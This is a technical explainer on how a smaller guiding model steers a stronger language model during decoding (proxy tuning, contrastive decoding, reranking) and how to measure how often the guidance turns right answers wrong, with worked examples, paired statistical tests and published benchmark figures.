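# When a weaker guiding model turns a stronger model's right answers wrong

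## How one language model steers another while it writes

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and a second model can change the output at each step. Engineers use this to adapt a trained model without retraining it. The second model, called the *guide*, is often much smaller. It uses its own scores to shift the first model's word choices, inserts words into the text, or ranks drafts to pick one. The first model is called the *stronger model* because it is more accurate on the task when working alone. Guidance often raises average accuracy, but it can also turn some of the stronger model's right answers wrong, and the average doesn't show how often that happens.

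### From scores to words

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given the text "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred rounds, and each round depends on every earlier pick.

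A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any particular total. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and total 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with a vocabulary of four words. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs, and the last two show what happens if a guide adds 0.5 to the logit of "the" and leaves the other logits unchanged.

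| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit with guide | Probability with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 1.2 | 0.37 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −0.5 | 0.07 |

Probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The margin is the gap between the first choice and a rival, here 0.3 between "all" and "the". To change the first choice, a guide has to raise the rival's logit relative to the first choice's by more than the margin.

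The effect of the push depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same text always gets the same continuation. In this example, a push of 0.2 doesn't change the chosen token, but a push of 0.5 does. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the unguided model has a 44% chance of producing "all", and the guide only changes the odds. Lowering the temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before applying softmax, brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1.

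A single changed token can redirect everything after it, because the model continues from the changed text. In a benign example from *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), the large model was about to continue a solution with "Now" or "We", but the guide made "Wait" the most likely next token, and a passage of self-correction followed. The same mechanism can start a needless correction of a sound solution.

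### Why anyone steers a finished model

People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. This is expensive for a large model, and outsiders cannot do it at all if the owner keeps the model's weights (the trained numbers inside it) private. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives both reasons for tuning a small model instead and applying the effect to a large one while it writes. Prompting requires no training, but *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that prompts need expert crafting for each task and that small changes of wording can shift performance a lot.

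Zhang and colleagues estimated that fully fine-tuning their 32-billion-parameter model would take eight large graphics processors. Guiding it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model required no training of the large model and used the same two processors as running the large model alone, though output slowed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second. The same small model also steered large models from three other developers.

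Steering a stronger model without its weights may still require other access to it. A method that adds or subtracts logits needs at least some of the stronger model's logits. Liu and colleagues managed a limited version on GPT-3.5 with only the five highest log probabilities at each step. Such a method also needs the models to share a vocabulary, or a mapping between their vocabularies. A method that ranks finished drafts needs only their text.

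A guide can act in four ways:

- It adds its preferences to the stronger model's logits, as in proxy tuning, where the added amount is the difference between a small model's logits after and before fine-tuning.
- It supplies preferences to subtract, as in contrastive decoding, where tokens gain if the stronger model favours them more than a weaker "amateur" does.
- It inserts words of its own into the text, and the stronger model continues from there.
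- It ranks candidates that the stronger model proposes, which may be single tokens, steps of reasoning or whole answers.

The labels in the literature don't match these categories exactly, so it is safer to classify a method by what the guide does to the output than by what a paper calls it. Wang and colleagues call both adding and subtracting "contrastive decoding", and reserve "guided decoding" for methods in which an outside function scores the options. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field into "reward guidance", where a model scores each candidate token, and "reference guidance", which blends the logits of two models.

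### Weaker at what?

Size is a poor guide to which model is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared Llama 2 models of 7 billion parameters, each tuned for a task, with the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The tuned models scored higher on all four tests: 68.9% versus 62.0% and 53.6% versus 43.9% on two sets of programming problems, 55.8% versus 45.2% on trivia questions, and 40.6% versus 9.6% on grade-school mathematics.

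The last of those gaps is weaker evidence about arithmetic ability than it seems. Liu and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, and they note that the untuned models struggled to address the question at all. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested an older untuned model of 65 billion parameters on the same kind of problem with eight worked examples in the prompt, and it got 51.0% right. So a large part of the small tuned model's contribution may be getting the large model to answer in the expected form. Which questions a large model gets right on its own also depends on the prompt. If it is badly prompted, it will get few right, and almost any guide will look harmless because there are few right answers to spoil.

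The pattern is more mixed with newer models. Zhang and colleagues measured their small guide, tuned for long step-by-step reasoning, and their large untuned model separately before combining them:

| Test | Small tuned guide (1.5 billion) | Large untuned model (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 18.8 | 8.3 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 |
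| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 28.9 | 36.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 |

The guide scores higher than the other model on three tests and lower on three, with competition mathematics tests in both groups. "Weaker" therefore has to refer to a particular test. Even there it describes an average, and each model will answer some questions correctly that the other gets wrong.

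### Overwrites and repairs

Guidance can help or harm the stronger model's answers at those disagreements. An *overwrite* is a question that the stronger model answers correctly without guidance and wrongly with it. A *repair* is the reverse. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right alone and 67 right with a guide. That result could come from seven repairs and no overwrites, or from 27 repairs and 20 overwrites. The difference matters to someone who already relied on the 60 right answers, but not to a user who cares only about the total.

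Zhang and colleagues accounted for both possibilities when they trained an improved guide. They collected questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, then trained the guide to prefer the correct solution, whether it came from the large model or from the guide itself. On the AMC test, guidance with the resulting model scored 63.7%. When they left out the examples where the large model was right, the score fell to 57.2%, the same as the large model's score with no guide. When they instead left out the examples where the guide was right, the score fell to 51.9%. These averages don't show how many correct answers the guide overwrote, but they suggest that a guide trained only to fix errors loses much of its benefit.

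### What it takes to know an answer

An overwrite matters more if the model knew the lost answer than if it got it by luck. Here, a model *knows* an answer if it gives that answer reliably over repeated runs. Lucky answers are common with sampling. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each run will be right at least once in six runs 88% of the time, but right in all six less than once in a thousand.

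Researchers differ on what counts as a model knowing a fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each factual question to a model with ten different prompts, and took one greedy and sixteen sampled answers per prompt. Greedy decoding was right under every prompt for 24% of the questions, and under some prompts for another 23%. Only sampling produced a right answer for 17%, and neither method did for 36%. The model therefore knew 64% of the facts by the loosest definition and 24% by the strictest. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the loose definition, counting one correct answer in several attempts as knowledge. *KScope* (2025) tests whether the model has a single most probable answer and whether that answer is right. A right answer with a probability of 40% can pass this test if every other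 answer is less likely.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, required six correct answers out of six, one greedy and five sampled. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got all six right for 66.0% of the questions, none right for 30.6%, and some right for the remaining 3.4%. This split is much cleaner than the earlier one, probably in part because ten prompts reveal more inconsistency than six draws do. The rule is also strict enough that a model that is right 90% of the time passes it only about half the time.

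A change of wording can make a model miss a question it has reliably answered correctly. Simhi and colleagues took questions that three models had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with a different preamble, such as an instruction to be truthful or a hesitant user's request for help. Between 3% and 14% of the answers turned wrong. Llama 3.1 had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered the Arctic fox. The new prompts also contained one worked example where the first test had three, so the preamble may not explain all of the errors. Since these answers changed without a guiding model, any count of the right answers a guide overwrites has to allow for some that would have changed anyway. This matters most when the guide works by inserting words, because that changes the text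 the stronger model continues from.

### Unsure, or confidently wrong

*Confidence* is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Software can compute it from the token probabilities, or a user can ask the model to state it. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

Language models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The error varied with difficulty. On the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, the models stated 34.2% confidence when their true chance of being right was 9.6%, while on easy tests most of them were underconfident,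 with the exception of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. If overconfidence is driven by how hard a question is for the particular model, a weak guide will be most overconfident on the questions where it can help least, though Michael and colleagues did not test guides.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research showing that next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated after pretraining, the first long stage of learning to predict text, and that later tuning makes their calibration significantly worse. In proxy tuning, the guide is a tuned model and the stronger model often is not, so the guide's confidence may be less reliable than the stronger model's.

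A wrong guide does more harm when it is confident than when it is unsure. If the software simply adds the guide's logits to the stronger model's in the four-word example, an entirely unsure guide leaves the stronger model's choice unchanged, because its logits are equal for all four words. A guide that confidently favours "the" by 2.0 over the other three words raises the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.78. The stronger model's confidence gives some protection. If it had favoured "all" by a margin of 3, greedy decoding would still have chosen "all".

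Repeating the question helps reveal when the guide is unsure, because its answers vary. But a confidently wrong guide gives the same wrong answer every time, so it looks just as consistent as a guide that is right. A rule that ignores the guide when its confidence is low will therefore block its unsure answers but not its confidently wrong ones. Simhi and colleagues found a similar problem in single models that gave wrong answers with high certainty despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Some methods for reducing errors worked well on average but failed disproportionately on those cases.

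## Measuring how often guidance turns right answers wrong

To count the right answers that a guide turns wrong, an evaluator has to run the same questions with and without the guide and compare the answers question by question. Papers that report an accuracy gain have usually done both runs, but few publish this comparison. Counting the changes is simple, but deciding which ones the guide caused is harder, because a language model's answers also vary between unguided runs.

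### The two-by-two table

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the questions, the prompt, the decoding settings and the rule for marking an answer right.
2. Run the stronger model on every question without the guide, then again with it, changing nothing else.
3. Sort the questions into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right only without the guide (overwrites), and right only with it (repairs).
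4. Compute two rates. The *overwrite rate* is the number of overwrites divided by the number of questions the model got right without guidance. The *repair rate* is the number of repairs divided by the number it got wrong without guidance.
5. Test whether the change in accuracy is larger than chance would produce.

Here are invented results for 1,000 questions:

| | Right with guide | Wrong with guide | Total |
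|---|---|---|---|
| Right without guide | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Wrong without guide | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 67%, even though guidance turns 90 right answers wrong. The overwrite rate is 90/600, or 15%, and the repair rate is 160/400, or 40%. The same 90 overwrites make up 9% of all questions and 27% of the errors in the guided output, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a published percentage.

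The names vary too. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calls the two rates "correction" and "corruption". *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which studies models that revise their own answers, uses "RecoveryRate" and "HarmRate". *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "retention rate", the share of right answers that stay right under guidance (91.1% to 94.4% in its three models). Subtracting the retention rate from 100% gives the overwrite rate.

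Both marks have to measure the same thing, as Reitich points out. Suppose a second model only labels answers as right or wrong. Comparing its labels with the truth shows how often it rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones, but it hasn't overwritten any answers. An answer is overwritten only when the software acts on the labels and returns a different one.

The usual test for step 5 is McNemar's (1947), which uses only the questions whose marks changed. If guidance had no effect on accuracy, each changed question would be as likely to be an overwrite as a repair. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum, which here is (160 − 90)² / 250 = 19.6. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 19.6 about once in 100,000 tries. With only a few changed questions, it is better to compute the exact probability,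 treating each change as a fair coin toss. For example, ten tosses give eight or more heads 5.5% of the time, so eight overwrites against two repairs could still be chance.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this exact version of the paired test to check whether a compressed model has lost accuracy, and it works equally well for guidance. They also show that comparing two averages as if they came from separate sets of questions can overstate the uncertainty. If two versions of a model each score about 50% and their marks differ on 10% of questions, the uncertainty is overstated by a factor of about 2.2. With the paired test and 25,282 questions, they could attribute a drop of only 0.79 points to lower-precision arithmetic.

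McNemar's test checks only for a net change, so it can't show that a guide does no damage. A guide with 90 overwrites (right answers turned wrong) and 90 repairs (wrong answers turned right) gets a statistic of zero. A confidence interval on the overwrite rate is more useful for judging how many right answers are lost. In the invented example, that interval runs from about 12% to 18%.

### What averages alone can tell

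When a paper gives only the two averages, a reader can still work out limits. Let *a* be the accuracy without guidance and *g* the accuracy with it. Then *g* equals *a*, minus the overwrites, plus the repairs, with everything measured as a share of all questions. If accuracy falls, overwrites must account for at least the whole fall, *a* − *g*. They can't exceed *a*, because the guide can only overwrite answers that were right. Nor can they exceed 1 − *g*, because every overwrite is a wrong answer in the guided run. So:

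max(0, *a* − *g*) ≤ overwrites ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *g*)

In a proxy-tuning test on trivia questions by Liu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 62.7%. The guide could therefore have turned right answers wrong on anywhere from 0 to 37.3% of all questions. At the upper limit, it would have overwritten 83% of the large model's right answers and corrected all of its wrong ones. That is hard to believe, but the averages don't rule it out. They also don't show that the true figure is near the middle of the range, so the midpoint is not an estimate.

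The distance between the limits is the smallest of *a*, 1 − *a*, *g* and 1 − *g*, so they are much closer together when either accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Reitich applied the same reasoning to an older published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 must have overwritten between 8 and 17 right answers. The repair rate is completely unknown, because GPT-4 could have repaired any number of its nine wrong answers, from none to all.

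A little more information can narrow the range a lot:

- **Rules of the procedure.** In another version of the GPT-4 test, the software knew which answers were right and left those alone. The score rose from 191 to 195, so there were exactly four repairs and no overwrites.
- **Scores by subject.** If overall accuracy rises but the score in one subject falls from 80 to 60 out of 100, there are at least 20 overwrites in that subject.
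- **How often the answer changed at all.** Overwrites and repairs together can't exceed the number of changed answers. If guidance had changed 30% of the answers in the trivia test, overwrites could be at most half of 30 − 17.5, or about 6% of all questions.

### When a helpful guide becomes harmful

Call the repair rate *c* and the overwrite rate *h*. Guidance adds *c* × (1 − *a*) to accuracy through repairs and removes *h* × *a* through overwrites. The two cancel when

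*a* = *c* / (*c* + *h*)

The guide helps on average when the model's accuracy alone is below this break-even point, and hurts when it is above. For the invented guide, the break-even point is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Suppose the operator swaps in a stronger model that gets 80% right alone, and both rates stay the same. The guide now repairs 80 of 200 wrong answers and overwrites 120 of 800 right ones, so accuracy falls to 76%. Accuracy falls because the stronger model gives the guide fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to overwrite.

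Reitich and Zhang published the counts needed to work out the break-even point for real systems:

| Source | Model answering | Second input | Overwrites | Repairs | Accuracy | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reitich | Llama 3.2 | Solution by Mistral | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 83.8% → 67.4% | 59% |
| Reitich | Mistral | Solution by Llama 3.2 | 10 of 173 (5.8%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) | 34.6% → 85.2% | 93% |
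| Zhang | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Its own first answer | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 17.4% → 43.0% | 65% |
| Zhang | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Its own first answer | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 89.3% → 88.2% | 87% |

The first row directly measures a weaker guide's effect on a stronger model. On its own, Mistral solved 34.6% of the 500 arithmetic problems, compared with 83.8% for Llama 3.2. When Llama tried the problems again, given Mistral's worked solutions, it got more than a quarter of the ones it had previously solved wrong. Mistral's solutions also corrected about 40% of Llama's errors, which could have made them look useful if Llama had been less accurate to begin with.

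No second model was involved in Zhang's two cases, but they show how much the starting accuracy matters. Both models repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers. The larger one had less than a third of the smaller one's overwrite rate and still lost accuracy, because it started with 2,921 right answers to lose and only 349 wrong ones to repair. (The smaller model was doing grade-school mathematics and the larger one reading comprehension, so this doesn't show which is better at revising.)

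The more accurate a model is, the higher the repair rate must be relative to the overwrite rate for guidance to break even. Reitich notes that it must be three times as high for a model that is right 75% of the time, and 19 times as high for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a guide that overwrites more than 5.3% of right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

These calculations assume that the rates carry over to the new model, which probably won't be exactly true. A better model's remaining errors tend to be on harder questions, so a weak guide may repair fewer of them. The better model's right answers may also have larger margins over the alternatives, so the guide may overwrite fewer. The rates also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich grouped arithmetic problems by how deeply their operations were nested and used rates from two samples to predict guided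 accuracy on a third. Predictions from pooled rates were off by less than a point when the mix stayed the same, but by 7 points on average when the test contained only one level of nesting. Using separate rates for each level roughly halved that error. The break-even figure is therefore best used as a warning to measure again whenever the stronger model or its workload changes.

It also treats an overwrite and a missed repair as equally bad. Zhang's formula for the value of a revision allows a different weight, but the experiments don't vary it. If an overwrite counts double, the break-even accuracy becomes *c* / (*c* + 2*h*). For the invented guide, this lowers the break-even accuracy from 73% to 57%, so the guide does more harm than good even at the original accuracy of 60%.

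### Separating overwrites from noise

Some right answers turn wrong without a guide, even with greedy decoding. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the identical command at temperature zero, and the mark changed on 1.31% of questions. Changing the software or hardware, which in theory makes no difference, changed the mark on up to 2.8%. The cause is rounding. The order in which a computer adds low-precision numbers can affect the last digits, and that can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Sampling has a much bigger effect, and a temperature of 0.3 changed about 20% of the marks on a benchmark of 12,032 questions.

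The basic control is to run the stronger model twice without the guide and fill in the same table for those two runs. Suppose that of the 1,000 invented questions, the model always gets 500 right, never gets 300 right, and gets the other 200 right half the time. Its first run gets about 600 right, including about 100 by luck. The second run misses about 50 of those 100, an apparent overwrite rate of 8.3% without any guide. Noise of that size would account for 50 of the 90 overwrites in the example and 50 of the 160 repairs. Subtracting this noise gives only a rough estimate of the guide's effect, because guidance can also make answers more or less variable.

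Running each question many times shows more clearly whether guidance hurts. If a model gets a question right in 19 of 20 unguided runs and 6 of 20 guided ones, the loss is real. But if the evaluator picks questions because the model did well on them without the guide, some of those results will have been luck, and the model will do worse on those questions next time even without the guide. To avoid blaming the guide for that drop, the evaluator can use one batch of unguided runs to pick the questions the model reliably gets right, then compare the guided runs with a fresh unguided batch.

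Repeated sampling also makes smaller net changes detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from sampling answers to a fixed question from the noise from the choice of questions. The first kind is usually larger, and averaging over repeated samples reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test if the evaluator takes one sample per question and doesn't pair the models' results by question. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Extra samples don't reduce the second kind of noise, so the evaluator still needs enough questions.

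A guide that inserts text needs a stricter control, because any added text or extra step can disturb an answer. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs it had written that passed their tests. Revision alone broke 28 of them, and revision with help written by Mistral in the prompt broke 100. Of those 100, 83 survived revision without the help, while 11 other programs broke only without it. The overwrite rate with help was 28%, but about 8 points of that came from asking for a revision at all.

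### Why "at least one of eight" hides losses

Many papers sample several answers and count a question as solved if any of them is right. This measure, often called pass@8 when there are eight samples, is a poor way to detect overwrites. If a guide cuts a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 90% to 30%, the chance of at least one right answer in eight falls only from almost 100% to 94%, even though a user who receives a single answer will get a wrong one seven times as often.

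*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used this measure and counted 152 repairs and only 3 overwrites in a test where the guide was the more capable model. But the measure can miss a drop in average accuracy, as the paper's results for another model show. With light guidance, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 72.0%, while the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight rose from 93% to 97%. Counting a question only if all eight answers are right would make such damage easier to detect. In the example above, that figure would fall from 43% to almost zero.

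Counting changes in single samples can also overstate the harm. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) measures how often each sampled answer flips, then takes the most common answer across samples. An isolated change from right to wrong may not change the winning answer. The evaluator should grade the answer the user receives, whether that is one sample or the winner of a vote.

### Errors in marking

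A guide can change whether an answer is marked correct without changing the answer itself. Liu and colleagues scored trivia questions by exact match with a list of accepted answers. This method can mark "I believe it was Paris" wrong, so a guide that shortens it to "Paris" is counted as correcting the answer even though it supplied no knowledge. A guide can also strongly affect format. In their mathematics results, more than 99.7% of the guided outputs put the final answer after four hash signs, a convention that only the small tuned model had learned. If a guide disrupts a format the scoring software expects, right answers will be marked wrong and falsely counted as overwritten.

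Length limits can distort the table too. Zhang found 27 repairs and 31 overwrites when a reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, reconsidered its answers to 1,319 problems. But the model used up its reasoning allowance before finishing 650 of the first attempts and 546 of the second, so some of those changes may reflect where the reasoning was cut off. In another of Zhang's runs, the same 533 answers were right before and after revision, but the software's rule had kept the original answer in 1,301 of 1,319 cases. Finding no overwrites is reassuring only if the guide was actually changing the output.

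The simplest precaution is to add "unreadable" as a third category alongside right and wrong, and to report how many answers fall into it with and without the guide. Unreadable answers should stay in the count, because a user who gets one in place of a right answer has still lost the right answer. Marking the answers by a second method also helps. Lin and colleagues marked answers with a language model, then confirmed that exact matching gave the same trends. Checking by hand is manageable because it only has to cover the questions whose result changed, which is 250 out of 1,000 in the invented example.

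### Tracing an overwrite to the guide

The next step, after allowing for noise and marking errors, is to run the guiding model alone on the questions where guidance turned a right answer wrong and compare its answers with the guided output.

| The guide's own answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | The guide's error carried over |
| A different wrong answer | Combining the models produced a new error |
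| The right answer | The guide disrupted the stronger model's working, or the change was noise |

A new error that matches the guide's answer doesn't prove that the guide caused it. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two unrelated errors will match a third of the time, and real models often make the same mistakes. The second unguided run shows how often new errors match the guide's answer without guidance. If 70% of the new errors under guidance match, and 40% of those in the second unguided run do too, the guide's answers probably explain some of the overwrites but far from all of them.

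Recording how much probability the guide gave its own answer is also useful, because a rule that ignores the guide when that probability is low won't stop wrong answers to which the guide gave high probability.

The comparison needs adjusting for other kinds of guidance. Contrastive decoding subtracts the amateur's scores, so the suspicious cases are those in which the amateur favoured the *right* answer. When the guide ranks candidates, the wrong answer always comes from the stronger model, and the evaluator should check whether a right answer was available and whether the order of the candidates affected the choice. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers that Llama 3.2 had given to each of 200 problems. The estimated overwrite rate was 1.7% when Llama's original answer was listed first and 8.4% when the same four answers were shuffled. The first figure was low in good part because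 Qwen tended to pick whichever answer came first.

### Forking at a single token

Forking takes more computation than comparing final answers, but it shows which of several hundred tokens made the answer wrong. The evaluator takes a guided answer, finds a point where the guide changed the token, and keeps the text before it. One branch continues with the guide's token and the other with the token the stronger model would have chosen. The stronger model then completes each branch many times with no further guidance. If 9 of 25 completions are right after the guide's token and 22 of 25 are right after the stronger model's, that one token lowered the success rate by 52 percentage points.

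*CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 25 completions per branch, with matching random seeds, to measure how a small security model affected a larger model's code. That is enough to detect a large effect at a single fork, but not a modest effect. When both branches succeed about half the time, chance can easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more, so smaller effects only show up in averages over many forks.

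The first changed token is often harmless, such as "So" in place of "Therefore". The evaluator may have to repeat the test at later changes until the success rate drops. Turning guidance off after the fork isolates the effect of one token, while leaving it on also measures the effect of everything the guide does afterwards. Forks taken only from overwritten answers help explain how the damage happens, but they make the guide look worse than it is. To estimate the guide's average effect, the evaluator also needs forks from answers that the guide repaired or left unchanged.

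## Adding a small tuned model's preferences: proxy tuning

Proxy tuning steers a large model with the difference between two versions of a small one: the *untuned guide*, and the *tuned guide* that fine-tuning makes of it. At each step, the software runs all three models on the same text and computes a new logit for every token:

guided logit = stronger model's logit + α × (tuned guide's logit − untuned guide's logit)

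The part in brackets is the *offset*. The number α sets the strength of the guidance and is 1 in most experiments. The software picks a token from the guided logits as usual, and all three models continue from it. The offset is meant to capture what fine-tuning changed in the small model, in the hope that the same change would suit the large one. The formula applies the offset even when the large model was already right.

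### When the offset overturns a right answer

Take a step where one token leads to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and the stronger model prefers the right one. Only the difference between the two offsets matters, so the wrong token overtakes the right one when

α × (offset of wrong token − offset of right token) > stronger model's margin

Here is an invented case with α = 1:

| | Right token | Wrong token |
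|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 5 | 3 |
| Tuned guide | 1 | 4 |
| Untuned guide | 2 | 2 |
| Offset (tuned − untuned) | −1 | +2 |
| Guided logit | 4 | 5 |

The stronger model scores the right token 2 higher than the wrong one, but the offset shifts the difference by 3 towards the wrong token, so greedy decoding picks the wrong token. With sampling between these two tokens, the chance of the right one falls from 88% to 27%. The right token would have kept the higher score if α had been below two thirds.

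### Shared errors cancel

In that example, the tuned guide's confidence in the wrong token does harm only because the untuned guide lacks the same confidence. If the untuned guide had also given the two tokens logits of 1 and 4, the offset would be zero for both, and the stronger model's answer would not change. The next table keeps the stronger model's logits at 5 and 3 and varies the guides. Each pair of numbers gives the right token first.

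| What tuning did to the guide | Untuned guide | Tuned guide | Guided logits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught it the error | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 5 | Wrong |
| Left its error unchanged | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 5, 3 | Right |
| Weakened its error | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | 6, 2 | Right |
| Weakened its preference for the right token | 6, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 4 | Wrong |

The tuned guide favors the wrong token by the same margin in the first three rows, but it causes an overwrite in only one of them and strengthens the right answer in the third. In the last row, all three models rank the right token above the wrong one, yet their combination picks the wrong one. With α at 1, the guided margin is the stronger model's margin plus the tuned guide's minus the untuned guide's, which in the last row gives 2 + 3 − 6 = −1.

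So the tuned guide's confidence alone doesn't predict damage. An evaluator who traces an overwrite by running the tuned guide without the stronger model has to run the untuned guide too.

Cancellation also makes the method useful. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model responds with a place, as it should, but can't identify the right city. The small untuned model can't either, and it also gives high probability to his year of birth. Subtracting the untuned model's preferences from the tuned model's removes most of their shared uncertainty about the city and leaves a push towards naming a place, while the large model supplies the right city.

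Errors that the two guides don't share grow when one guide's logits are subtracted from the other's. If each guide's logits are off by an independent random amount of the same typical size, their difference is off by about 1.4 times as much. *EpiCoDe* (2025) derives a similar result for contrastive decoding, where subtracting a model with unrelated errors moves the scores further from the ideal ones. This is a reason to choose as proxy tuning's untuned guide the exact model that the tuned guide started from. A similar model would add differences unrelated to the tuning.

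### The offset as a reward

Mitchell and colleagues arrived at the same formula by treating a tuned model as the result of maximising a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Under that assumption, the reward for any answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for that answer to the untuned model's. Proxy tuning applies the reward implied by the small tuned and untuned models to the large model, which is why they call the method *emulated fine-tuning*.

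The derivation reweights whole answers. The software only approximates this, because it chooses one token at a time and rescales the probabilities to total 1 at every step. Even an exact calculation would apply the small pair's reward, including its mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues combined small tuned models with large untuned ones from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, and had GPT-4 judge the answers to 256 prompts from each of two collections. On average, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy from replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one. This percentage measures improvement over the small tuned model, so we can't tell from it how many facts the large untuned model would have got right alone. GPT-4 was also a noisy judge, agreeing with human annotators 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error, although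 closer checking usually favoured GPT-4 where they differed.

They also tested a filter for noise. The formula multiplies the tuned guide's probability for each token by a ratio, the large untuned model's probability divided by the small untuned model's. When both untuned models assign a token a very low probability, this ratio can be very large without being informative. If the large model assigns one in a thousand and the small model one in a million, the token's weight goes up a thousandfold. The filter keeps the ratio only for the tuned guide's most probable tokens, which together make up a share *p* of its probability, and sets it to 1 for the rest.

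| Share of the tuned guide's probability kept | Factual errors per prompt |
|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 0.300 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 |
| 0.90 | 0.352 |
| 0.80 | 0.348 |

The gain at 0.95 is about one error in 90 prompts, too little to rely on. The rise at 0.90 is nearly five times as large. One possible reason is that the filter also stops the large model from raising the probability of a token to which the tuned guide gives almost none. When only the large model has learned the fact, that token may well be the right one, so a filter meant to remove noise can also cause overwrites.

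### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues named proxy tuning and published its first broad set of benchmark results. They used Llama 2, a model family from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models, one tuned and one untuned, steered untuned models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. The tuned model in the pair was a chat model for TruthfulQA (817 often misleading questions about common misconceptions), a model trained on trivia for TriviaQA, and a Python model for the two programming tests.

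| Test | Large model | Large model alone | Tuned guide alone | Guided | Large model tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70 billion | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 70 billion | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers both true and informative | 70 billion | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| CodexEval (programming) | 13 billion | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 |
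| CodexEval (programming) | 70 billion | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (programming) | 13 billion | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| DS-1000 (programming) | 70 billion | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

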